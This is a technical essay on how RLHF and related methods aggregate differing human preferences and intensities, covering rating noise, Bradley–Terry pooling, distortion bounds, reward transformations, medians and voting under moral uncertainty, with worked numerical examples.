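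Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, but it also gave the models about three times as many ratings to learn from. The unanimous set was much smaller than the others because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, since both give each reply a single rating. Ratings of 1, 1 and 5 become 1 under majority voting and 2 after averaging and rounding, so only averaging takes the dissenter's intensity into account. Averaging reduced toxicity much more than majority voting, which supports keeping information about intensity when that is the aim, but the experiment didn't measure how well the models satisfied each rater.

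### What an extreme rating shows

A rating of 0 or 100 has several possible explanations, which predict different things. A lot may be at stake for the person. The person may also habitually use the ends of the scale, answer carelessly or arbitrarily, or exaggerate deliberately.

| Explanation | If the person rates the same answer again | Where the extreme ratings appear | If an extreme rating has a cost |
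|---|---|---|---|
| Real stakes | Similar rating | On matters important to the person | The person often pays |
| Habit | Similar rating | On almost everything | The person rarely pays |
| Noise | Often a different rating | Anywhere | No clear pattern |
| Exaggeration | Similar rating while it has influence | Where the person hopes to change the result | The person rarely pays |

Repeated ratings are the simplest test for noise. In PRISM, participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number it recorded. Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated identical replies, usually because two related models gave the same answer to one prompt. The median difference between that person's ratings was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. When different people rated the same reply to the same prompt, the average range was 35.4 points. People therefore differ far more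 from one another than imprecise use of the slider can explain.

Small gaps between ratings are less reliable. Partly because of these results, Kirk and colleagues treated differences of up to 5 points as ties. By that standard, only the third rater had a clear preference, since the other two rated A at 55 and B at 50.

Ratings look less stable when more time passes between them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM for nearly identical items that one person had rated more than once, and found differences of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers take this as a sign that the person had no real preference. That seems likely, but the middle rating may come from an untouched slider, since PRISM ratings cluster at 50, where the slider starts. Participants also saw up to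 four replies at once and may have judged each one against the others.

This kind of noise may not cancel out. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Consistency and high ratings may be linked partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing the inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

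Asking people to repeat their ratings can't separate real stakes from a habit of rating things extremely, since both produce stable ratings. Survey researchers call this habit extreme response style, a tendency to choose the ends of a scale partly regardless of the question. *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling* notes that long-term studies find such styles fairly stable personal traits. Researchers measure the habit by asking about a range of unrelated things. *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces* used 16 such statements, including "I am a homebody" and "I eat more than I should", and counted how often each person chose an end of the scale. Someone with the habit would choose the ends for many of these statements, while someone who feels strongly about one subject would choose them for only a few.

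Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026), in *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, analyzed attitude questions from PISA, an international survey of students aged about 15. They found differences in extreme responding, the tendency to choose the ends of a rating scale, in the great majority of cases across countries, years and subjects. Teenagers filling in a school questionnaire may behave differently from paid annotators. The researchers also point out that extreme responding has no natural neutral point, so the data can show that one person uses the ends more than another, but not whether the first exaggerates or the second holds back.

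PRISM would allow a similar test, because its participants had some conversations about anything they liked and others about their values or controversial subjects. A person who uses the whole scale for greetings and recipes as well as for abortion probably does so out of habit. If their range widens only for abortion, they more plausibly have a real stake in it. The test is imperfect, since the models may also have given more varied answers on abortion. Kirk and colleagues describe the same difficulty with someone who gives low ratings throughout. The person may be strict, or every model may serve people like them badly, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. In the second case, adjusting the ratings to a common level would erase a real complaint.

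PRISM provides little evidence about exaggeration because participants had almost no reason to exaggerate. The model they rated highest continued the conversation, so they had a reason to put their favorite first, but they gained nothing by widening its lead. When an average decides between two answers and people know it, anyone who prefers A does best by giving A 100 and B 0. If all three raters in the first example did this for their preferred answer, A would win by 66.7 to 33.3. The average would then be a majority vote and would contain no information about who cared most.

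People have less reason to exaggerate when giving an extreme rating means giving something up. For example, a developer could let people report a larger gap on one question only if they give up influence on others. Someone who accepts that trade shows that this question matters more to them than the questions where they gave up influence. It doesn't show that the question matters more to them than to another person, who may have refused the trade because every question was important to them.

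## Intensity in pairwise comparisons

Most preference data for language models consist of choices between two answers, not ratings. As *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out, such a choice doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. The data still contain some information about strength, because people with strong preferences pick the same answer more reliably. But each annotator gets only one vote per comparison, however much they have at stake.

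### Fitting one reward to a mixed group

The Bradley–Terry model is the standard model of pairwise choices. If answer A is worth g more units of reward to someone than answer B, the probability that this person picks A is

σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

The log-odds of picking A then equal the gap g. Someone with a gap of 0.1 picks A 52.5% of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to 88%, and a gap of 5 raises it to 99.3%.

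When developers fit a single reward to everyone's choices between two answers, and have plenty of data, the fitted difference between the answers' rewards is the log-odds of the pooled vote. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 2 units and 40% prefer B by 5. B has the higher average reward, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8. But under a logistic choice model, people pick A with probability 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.531, so the fitted reward is higher for A. The next table varies the strength of the minority's preference.

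| Minority's preference for B | Average gap (A − B) | Pooled probability of picking A | Fitted gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | 0.636 | +0.56 |
| 2 | +0.4 | 0.576 | +0.31 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 0.531 | +0.12 |
| 50 | −18.8 | 0.528 | +0.11 |

Making the minority's preference ten times as strong, from 5 to 50, lowers the pooled probability by less than 0.003.

Each person's influence on the result is σ(g) − 1/2, and A wins when the average of this quantity across people is positive. It is 0.025 for a gap of 0.1, 0.38 for a gap of 2 and 0.493 for a gap of 5, and it never exceeds 0.5. Someone who is completely certain can therefore outvote 20 people with an opposing gap of 0.1, but only one person with an opposing gap of 2. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a similar example in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit. The other 30% can't win however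 strong their preference is, because the majority's option always gets at least 51% of the pooled vote.

When gaps are small, σ(g) is approximately the straight line 1/2 + g/4, so the pooled model comes close to the plain average. Dividing all the gaps in the 60–40 example by ten gives preferences of 0.2 and 0.5. People then pick A with probability 0.481. The fitted gap is −0.076 and the average gap is −0.08, so B now wins under both the pooled model and the plain average.

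Pooled fitting resembles a plain average when preferences are mild and a majority vote when they are strong. It stops a utility monster from deciding a comparison alone, but it also limits the influence of a minority with a lot at stake. Strategic annotators would always pick the answer they prefer, which would raise A's share from 53% to 60% and turn pooled fitting into a majority vote. They would do the same to an average of ratings. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such rules can be useful, because nobody gains by exaggerating when each person can only vote for or against on every question.

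### Consistent choices and high stakes

The reward gap between two options in a Bradley–Terry model measures how consistently someone chooses one over the other. An annotator with a trivial preference for British spelling may follow it 99% of the time, which gives a gap of about 4.6. A patient choosing between two confusing answers about a serious illness may waver, which gives a small gap even though much more is at stake. Treating log-odds as rewards that can be compared across people assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. The theoretical results below rely on this assumption, which is similar to assuming that people's numerical ratings are comparable because they share a scale.

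### What happens to influence when answers share features

Aouad and colleagues also analyze reward models that score many answers at once. Like Wojtowicz and colleagues, they represent each person's preferences by a vector of weights on the answers' features and assume that the differences in features between answers follow a normal distribution. They prove that pooled fitting produces a weighted average of people's preference vectors. Each person's weight in that average is the average variance of their choices, σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), which is highest for people who are nearly indifferent.

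Even in the limit, fitting gives some influence to the people who care most, so the conclusion that it ignores them is overstated. A person's weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of their preference vector, so their influence, which is the weight times the length, levels off at a positive amount. If the gaps between a person's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, making their preferences ten times as strong multiplies their influence by about 1.9, compared with 10 under a plain average. Beyond that, extra strength adds almost nothing, as in the case of two answers.

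### How much average reward pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average reward can be lost by learning from choices alone. A method's distortion is the best possible average reward divided by the average reward the method achieves, in the worst case. A method with a distortion of 2 may therefore achieve only half of the best possible average. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a person picks A over B with probability σ(β × difference in reward). This makes β the largest log-odds with which anyone can favor one answer over another. If people pick their worst answer over their best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

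When each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited annotators. At β = 4.6 this is 2.34. The proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake. For instance, let 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, and adjusting the minority's size slightly makes the split exact. The special answer has an average reward of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. With many answers to choose from, any method will probably miss it. The minority loses here because single votes don't contain the necessary information, so a better fitting method wouldn't help.

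The bound depends on the limited range of rewards. If some people had gaps of 50 units, β would have to be at least 50, and the bound would rise to 25. It also depends on the zero point. Adding 1 to every reward in the example would reduce the ratio from 2.3 to 1.1 without changing anybody's choices.

Gölz and colleagues then compare reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). NLHF looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time, and it does so without fitting a reward.

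| Method | Worst-case distortion | At β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least the bound above | 2.34 |
| NLHF | Equal to the bound | 2.34 |
| RLHF, free to move far from the original model | At most the bound squared | At most 5.5 |
| RLHF, kept close to the original model | Can grow exponentially with β | No general limit |

The exponential loss in the last row comes from an example in which pooling gives a small minority too much influence. In the example, β is 4.6. Of 100 people, 96 value answer C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other four value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Almost every comparison in the data is between C and another answer. B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so the fitted reward ranks B above A, even though A's average reward is 0.21 and B's is 0.04. If the original model almost never produces C, the limit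 on drift keeps C rare, and training shifts probability from A to B.

The majority's preference for A over B barely shows in these data, because those 96 people reject both in favor of C. At β = 10, a minority of one person in 6,000 is enough to put B first, although A's average reward is about 600 times higher. Pooled fitting therefore reliably limits a high-intensity stakeholder's influence only when annotators compare the competing answers directly. But the example is fragile, since at β = 4.6 A ranks first again if just 1% of A's comparisons are against B.

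### RLHF with clipped rewards

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and those the original model produces. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme fitted rewards before training the policy. Let m be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the original model. They prove that, in a representative range of settings, distortion grows in proportion to β × m, apart from logarithmic factors. A thousandfold mismatch gives m = 6.9 and a millionfold mismatch gives m = 13.8, so even a severe mismatch has a moderate effect.

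Without a mismatch, distortion is of order β when both answers in each comparison are drawn independently from the original model, β is at least 1, and the number of comparisons is unlimited (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*). No method that learns from one comparison per person can improve on this rate of growth, though NLHF may have a smaller constant.

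The finding is strong evidence that the exponential example isn't typical of RLHF. Developers can also avoid much of the mismatch by asking annotators to compare answers from the model that is about to be trained. But the lower bound still applies, so clipping can't recover the preferences of the 19% in the earlier example.

### Fitting the majority's choice

A standard reward model is trained to match the percentage of people who picked each answer. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues is instead designed only to rank the majority's choice first in as many pairs as possible. To use it, developers would replace the usual training loss with one that counts disagreements, smoothed so that a computer can optimize it.

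The method assumes that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for each person who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Under this assumption, the answer with the higher average reward always wins the majority vote, and the sign estimator recovers the correct ranking. When rewards are weighted sums of features, the estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

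Symmetry rules out cases where a minority has unusually strong preferences. In the 60–40 example, the average gap is −0.8, with the majority 2.8 units above it and the minority 4.2 units below. This distribution isn't symmetric, and the sign estimator picks A, as ordinary fitting does. The estimator's advantage is that it combines many pairs into one formula without giving extra weight to people who are nearly indifferent.

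Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer either answer in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a reward vector to each person and treated the average of these vectors as the true vector. The angle between the estimated and true vectors fell from 63° with ordinary fitting to 41° with the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from 12% to 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts people into two, three or five groups.

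The simulated people disagreed only mildly. For a typical pair of answers, two people's probabilities of picking the first differed by 10 percentage points on average. The sign estimator's advantage grew when the researchers moved everyone further from the average, but that enlarged existing disagreements without adding a small, intense minority. The experiment provides good evidence that the method reduces a bias in ordinary fitting but weak evidence about high-intensity stakeholders.

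### Guarantees for each group

A system that knows something about its users can give different people different answers. If it could distinguish the two groups in the 60–40 example, it could give A to the majority and B to the minority, and the intensity of their preferences would not matter. Brodkey and colleagues extend the distortion bound to this setting. In their version, developers define the groups in advance, and a user can belong to several.

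Their algorithm keeps a separate policy for each group and serves each user a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. Each comparison updates the policies of all the groups the annotator belongs to. Under the same assumptions as Gölz and colleagues, and with enough data, every group gets at least the share of its best single policy's reward that the NLHF bound guarantees. The statistical error for a group shrinks with the square root of its number of annotators and grows only slowly with the number of groups. If a group's members share a favorite answer that the limit on drift permits, the group's distortion approaches 1.

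The first experiment used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The algorithm received one simulated choice per training participant, and the researchers measured reward using other participants' ratings. In the second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different personas. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group.

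| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-by-group policy | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, serving all four at random treated the worst-served group better than NLHF did, because NLHF raised the overall average by treating several groups worse. These results come from noiseless choices, which the theory's guarantees don't cover. With β = 4, the group-by-group policy still did better, with 1.09 versus 1.27 for coffee and 1.06 versus 1.32 for the answers.

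The researchers partly chose the groups themselves, and choosing among four coffees is a much easier problem than open-ended writing. Group policies also help only if the named groups reflect how people's preferences differ. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the original lower bound still holds when group membership gives no information about preferences, so group policies still underweight an intense minority spread evenly across all groups. Some decisions, such as whether a model should help anyone with a dangerous request, may need a single policy for everyone.

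### Asking the same person again

Developers can learn about intensity by asking each person to compare the same two answers several times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that the number of repetitions needed to rank options by average reward grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference between two averages, and proves that no method can improve on that rate.

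One method converts w wins in d comparisons into an estimated gap of H_w − H_(d−w), where H_k is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k. On average, this estimate gets very close to the person's real gap as d increases. In the 60–40 example, the expected average estimate starts to favor B at ten comparisons per person.

The method still limits how much intensity anyone can show. Someone who picks B all ten times gets an estimated gap of 2.93, whether their real gap is 5 or 50. The limit rises only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aiyer and Shao assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that β is fixed, which excludes gaps too large for the method to estimate.

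Inferring intensity from how consistently a person chooses also assumes that repeated choices are independent, which seems doubtful when people remember what they picked a minute ago. A person who repeats their first choice will look intense even if that choice was nearly arbitrary. Collecting enough repeated choices from each person would also be expensive. One early dataset from the model-comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

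*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using information that is easier to collect, the time people take to choose. In a common psychological model, people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If that model holds and rewards are weighted sums of features, response times make it possible to estimate average preferences even from anonymous, pooled choices. But reading speed and answer length also affect response times, and annotators who knew that quick choices counted more could click faster.

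### How intensity returns during training

As *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains, the standard training objective is the fitted reward averaged over prompts, minus λ times the drift from the original model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the best policy, which implies that

new log-odds = original log-odds + fitted gap/λ.

A wide fitted gap therefore moves the policy further than a narrow one. If λ is small, even a narrow gap can make the model produce the lower-scoring response rarely or never. In the 60–40 example, the fitted gap is only 0.12, but if the original model produced A and B equally often, λ = 0.05 would make the trained model produce A 92% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and proposes a different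 penalty, which makes the policy match the fitted probabilities, so the model would produce A 53% of the time.

Because a model uses the same network for all prompts, a habit it learns from a wide reward gap on one prompt can spread to others. Suppose a model must add safety warnings either everywhere or nowhere, and ten kinds of prompt are equally common. On each of nine kinds, the fitted reward is 0.3 lower with a warning, and on the tenth it is 3 higher. Warnings raise the total reward by 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, so the model adds them everywhere.

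On a single prompt, the fitted gap is wide only when annotators nearly agree. When 95% of choices go the same way, the gap is 2.9, about 24 times that of the 60–40 question. Contested questions therefore have little influence on shared habits, however much they matter to the people involved.

A group can gain a lot of influence if nobody else compares answers on its topic. When two people with reward gaps of 5 and 2 between the same pair of answers vote on that pair, the first has only 1.3 times as much influence as the second. If each instead compares answers to their own prompts, the fitted gaps are 5 and 2, a ratio of 2.5. If a group's choices are unanimous, the data place no upper limit on the fitted gap, and its size depends on how developers regularize the reward model. Maximizing the average fitted reward across prompts can then favor high-intensity stakeholders much as averaging people's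 rewards directly does.

Rescaling the training signal across the whole batch, a common training step, doesn't prevent this. The code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. This keeps the overall size of updates steady, but a prompt with ten times the spread of another before rescaling still has ten times the spread afterward. Gölz et al. and Brodkey et al. analyze one prompt at a time, so their guarantees don't limit influence that carries over from one prompt to another.

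## Limiting one stakeholder's pull without changing the exponent

A designer can keep the plain average and still reduce one person's influence by transforming each reward before averaging. If f is the transformation, a stakeholder's pull for a small change becomes

(1/n) × f′(u_i) × (change in u_i),

where f′(u_i) is the slope of f at that person's current reward. Without a transformation, the slope is 1 everywhere.

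Two trades show how the remedies differ. In both, nine people fall from 0, the reward for an ordinary, acceptable answer, to −1. In the first trade, a tenth person who is already content rises from 0 to 10. In the second, the tenth person is badly off and rises from −10 to 0. Each trade raises the sum of rewards by 1, so both count as improvements under the plain average. A designer who wants to stop utility monsters but protect people in serious trouble would reject the first trade and accept the second.

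### Hard caps

The simplest transformation is

f(u) = max(−c, min(c, u)),

which replaces every reward above c with c and every reward below −c with −c. The slope is 1 between the limits and 0 beyond them, so nobody can move the sum by more than 2c. With c = 5, the tenth person's gain counts as 5 in either trade and the other nine people's losses count as 9, so the capped average rejects both.

A cap, like the ends of a rating scale, treats a person with high stakes the same as someone who exaggerates. With a lower limit of −5, an answer that leaves a person at −30 and one that leaves them at −10 both count as −5, so that person has no influence on which of the two training favors. Removing the lower limit fixes this, and the second trade then raises the average, but anyone can gain influence by reporting a reward of −1,000.

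With c = 5, one person can outweigh at most nine others who each lose 1, so the right cap depends on the size of the group. The cap works only if it applies to each person's reward before averaging. The reward clipping that Oko and colleagues analyze instead caps scores that already pool everyone's choices.

### Concave transformations

A concave function flattens gradually instead of stopping at a limit. Lowering the exponent of a power mean has a similar effect, but it requires positive rewards, and the power function's slope grows without bound as a reward approaches zero. Two transformations from language-model training avoid both problems.

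Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed the log-sigmoid transformation,

f(r) = log σ(r − r_ref),

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model and r_ref is the reward of a reference answer that counts as good enough. Its slope is 1 − σ(r − r_ref). That is 0.5 at the reference, 0.12 two units above it and 0.88 two units below it. The slope fades toward 0 for very high rewards and approaches 1 for very low ones.

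Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a function that economists use to describe aversion to risk. With a threshold τ, their transformation is

- ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ) above the threshold, or ln(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1
- β(r − τ) at or below the threshold.

A larger γ flattens high rewards faster, and a larger β penalizes low rewards more. The chosen settings were γ = 1, β = 2 and τ = 0.

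The next table compares the rules, with the reference and the threshold both at 0. The last two columns show how much each trade changes the sum of the transformed rewards.

| Rule | Slope at −10 | Slope at +10 | First trade (0 to 10) | Second trade (−10 to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Cap at −5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Log-sigmoid | 1.00 | 0.00005 | −4.9 | +3.7 |
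| Utility-inspired | 2 | 0.09 | −15.6 | +2.0 |

Under both concave transformations, the first trade lowers the sum and the second raises it. With the log-sigmoid, one person's rise above the reference can add at most 0.69 to the sum, while one person's fall from 0 to −1 subtracts 0.62, so two such falls outweigh any rise by one person. The logarithm in the other transformation has no such limit, but the tenth person's reward would have to reach about 66 million to outweigh the other nine.

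People below the reference keep nearly all their pull, and their influence relative to others can grow. Under the plain average, someone rising from −10 to 0 outweighs up to nine people who each lose 1. Under the log-sigmoid, they outweigh up to 15, because the others start at the reference, where the slope is lower. This protects someone who is badly off and has genuinely high stakes. It would also preserve the full influence of Chappell's suffering monster, which he would accept, and of anyone who exaggerates their complaints. But neither transformation creates a priority monster, because neither slope grows without limit.

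### From several reward models to several people

Wang et al. and Maura-Rivero et al. designed these formulas to combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A particular justification for using the log-sigmoid this way is that the transformed reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good, if "good" means better than the reference answer. Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At a standard setting of the drift penalty, training on raw rewards multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on transformed rewards multiplies it by only 1.01.

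If the two judgments are independent, the sum of two transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good in both respects. An answer that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness has the same total raw reward as one that beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% of the time on harmlessness. After the transformation, training favors the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

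In experiments with small language models, Wang and colleagues found that the transformed reward did better than the raw one at every amount of drift from the original model. It also made the models less likely to exploit shortcuts that the reward models scored too highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a professional. Using 0 as the reference for every prompt made the results worse, so the reference has to depend on the prompt.

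Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward when training Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter model. Another language model compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum of the rewards. Excluding ties, it chose the new model's answers 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. It rated 55% of the harmlessness comparisons as ties.

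This is weaker evidence than it looks. An appendix reports runs that transformed the helpfulness reward instead. In one, γ = 0, β = 1 and τ = −3, which reduces the formula to r + 3. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, yet the model also won 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. Adding 5 instead of 3 gave 47% and 57%. Differences as large as the main result can therefore arise from the training process alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the shape of the transformation caused the improvement.

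Wang and colleagues aim to satisfy every property, which they distinguish from combining many people's conflicting preferences. But the calculations about slope and pull apply unchanged to people. Each person's zero point still doesn't matter, because adding a constant to all of someone's rewards also adds it to their reference. The reference could be, for example, the 85th percentile of that person's rewards for the model's usual answers, as Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness. A habitually strict rater would then have a low reference and gain no advantage.

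The interpretation carries over less well to a large population, because hardly any answer is good for everyone, while an answer that is good in every respect is a reasonable goal with two reward models. If 1,000 people each independently find an answer good with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them do is about 0.00004. The sum still ranks answers by the geometric mean of people's probabilities of preferring the answer to their reference. Adding log-sigmoid rewards therefore means using the exponent p = 0 on these probabilities instead of on rewards.

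Units remain a problem because someone whose reported rewards are all ten times too large still has about ten times the pull when they are well below their reference.

### Medians and trimmed means

A trimmed mean limits the influence of extreme values by dropping a fraction k of the values at each end and averaging the rest. As k approaches one half, it becomes the median. With ten people and k = 0.1, each trade lowers both the trimmed mean and the median from 0 to −1, because both leave out the tenth person's extreme reward and everyone else loses 1.

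In a trimmed mean, a small change in the reward of someone in the trimmed tails has no effect, and everyone else has slightly more weight than in the plain average. In the median of an odd number of people's rewards, the person in the middle has all the weight. If three people's rewards change from 1, 5 and 9 to 2, 4 and 10, the median falls from 5 to 4, even though two people gain 1 each and only one person loses 1.

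*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) studies these rules for an agent that is uncertain which moral theory is right. Each theory scores the available actions and is weighted by its credence, the agent's degree of belief in it. Fanaticism is the problem that a theory with very little credence can determine the agent's choice if its scores are large enough.

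In one example, a firefighting robot has time to enter only one of two rooms. The left room has an even chance of containing four people, and the right room contains one person in immediate danger. Under a utilitarian theory with 99% credence, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. Under a deontological theory with 1% credence and a strict duty to save the person in view, they score −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted averages are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot enters the right room. Trimming 10% from each end removes the deontological theory, and the robot enters the left room.

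The weighted average and maximin are both provably vulnerable to fanaticism at any credence, however small. A trimmed mean is safe from theories whose combined credence is at most k, and the median is safe from any group of theories with less than half the total credence.

Limiting one stakeholder's pull in this way can also hide severe harm to a minority. For example, 100 people all have a reward of 5, and a new policy would raise 91 of them to 5.01 and lower the other nine to −100. The plain average would fall from 5 to −4.4, but the trimmed mean with k = 0.1 would rise to 5.01, because it leaves out the ten lowest rewards, which include those of all nine victims. The median would rise even with 49 victims.

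Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once one theory has more than half the credence, the median depends on that theory alone, whatever the stakes, and they suggest a moderate k as a compromise. Ignoring people is harder to defend than ignoring theories, because a theory with 1% credence is probably false and its enormous stakes probably don't exist, while a person who makes up 1% of a population does exist and may really be suffering.

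Medians are useful when people might exaggerate, because someone already above the median can't raise it by reporting a higher number. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) proves that a related rule, which chooses the middle of people's favorite positions on a scale, is the only efficient rule that meets two robustness conditions, one of which limits the influence of outliers.

However, a median gives little protection when few people rate each item. If only one person rates an answer, that person's rating is the median. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore choose the score z that minimizes

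z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θ_i|,

where θ_i is person i's rating and L is the most that adding or removing one person can change the score. The first term holds the score near 0 until enough people pull it away. With L = 0.1, a single rating of 1,000 produces a score of 0.1. If everyone rates an answer at 5, it takes 50 people to bring the score up to 5.

They also propose a capped mean whose cap widens as more people take part. If all ratings lie between −50 and 50, their theorem guarantees that it equals the plain mean once there are 400 raters for L = 1, or 4,000 for L = 0.1, so a smaller L, which limits each person more tightly, requires more raters. With enough raters, someone with high stakes within that range can still outweigh many people with mild preferences, just as under the plain mean. If only a few people rate an answer, even someone with high stakes can barely move its score.

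### A common range or variance

Designers can also rescale each person's rewards to the same spread, either by setting the worst option to 0 and the best to 1, or by subtracting the person's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 then become the same as rewards of 0, 10 and 20, so multiplying all of someone's rewards by ten no longer changes their pull. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equalizing variance is the best way to give everyone an equal say. It quotes the economist Amartya Sen's objection that the 0-to-1 scale is no more symmetrical than others, such as one on which each person's utilities add up to 1. Language-model researchers use a similar step to combine different objectives. *GDPO* (2026) rescales each reward within a group of sampled answers before adding them, and *Decomposer* (2026)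 explains that rewards with high variance can otherwise dominate the sum. However, rescaling also removes real differences in intensity. If the designer rescales separately for each prompt, someone who barely cares about the answer has as much influence as someone whose health depends on it. Rescaling once across all prompts preserves the difference between prompts that matter to a person and prompts that don't, but a person with more at stake than others on every prompt still gets no extra influence.

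### Experiments with agents uncertain about morality

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) tests several of these ideas on simulated agents. In one scenario, a runaway trolley heads toward X people, and the agent can divert it toward one bystander. Under utilitarianism, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under deontology, which here counts only harm the agent causes, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

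If the agent adds the scores and has equal credence in both theories, it diverts the trolley when X is above 2. But nothing determines the unit of deontology's scores, so a designer could just as well use −10 instead of −1. The agent would then divert the trolley only when X is above 11. Since X ranged from 1 to 10 in the experiments, the choice of unit determines whether an agent with equal credence ever diverts the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman confirmed that this rescaling strongly affected their agents' behavior.

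The first alternative, Nash voting, gives each theory the same budget of votes to spend over an episode. A separate neural network casts each theory's votes and learns to maximize that theory's score, and the agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory. The units a theory uses no longer affect the outcome, but in a single trolley problem the stakes don't affect it either. Each network does best by spending its whole budget, so the theory with more credence wins whether X is 2 or 10.

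When an episode contained two trolley problems and the second X was unknown in advance, the networks learned to save votes if the first X was low. A budget reveals how strongly people care only when they face several decisions, and the same is true of letting annotators trade influence between questions.

Nash voting also missed compromises. In another version, the agent could push a large man onto the tracks, divert the trolley toward two people, or do nothing. Pushing was the best option under utilitarianism, doing nothing was the best under deontology, and diverting was an acceptable second choice under both. When both networks were given the identity of the theory they faced, the agent almost never diverted the trolley under Nash voting.

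The way a designer sets budgets can also change which side wins. Suppose each theory's budget equals its credence, and a vote uses up budget equal to the square of its size. Utilitarianism with 60% credence then gets a vote of √0.6 = 0.77, which beats deontology's √0.4 = 0.63. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with 20% credence each, their votes add up to 2 × √0.2 = 0.89, and deontology wins. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by using equal budgets and multiplying the votes by credence afterward. A designer who gives budgets to groups of people could create the same problem by dividing one group into two.

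The second alternative, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by their typical spread across the situations the agent meets. It responded to the stakes even in a single trolley problem, and it often chose the compromise when the agent had similar credence in the theories.

To see why, suppose X is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. The typical difference (root mean square) between utilitarianism's two scores is then 5.2, while deontology's is always 1. If the agent gives both theories equal credence, it diverts the trolley when (X − 1)/5.2 is above 1, which means X is above 6.2. Writing −10 instead of −1 for deontology doesn't change this threshold. But if the agent rescaled the scores separately for each trolley problem, X would cancel out, and variance voting would ignore the stakes, as Nash voting does.

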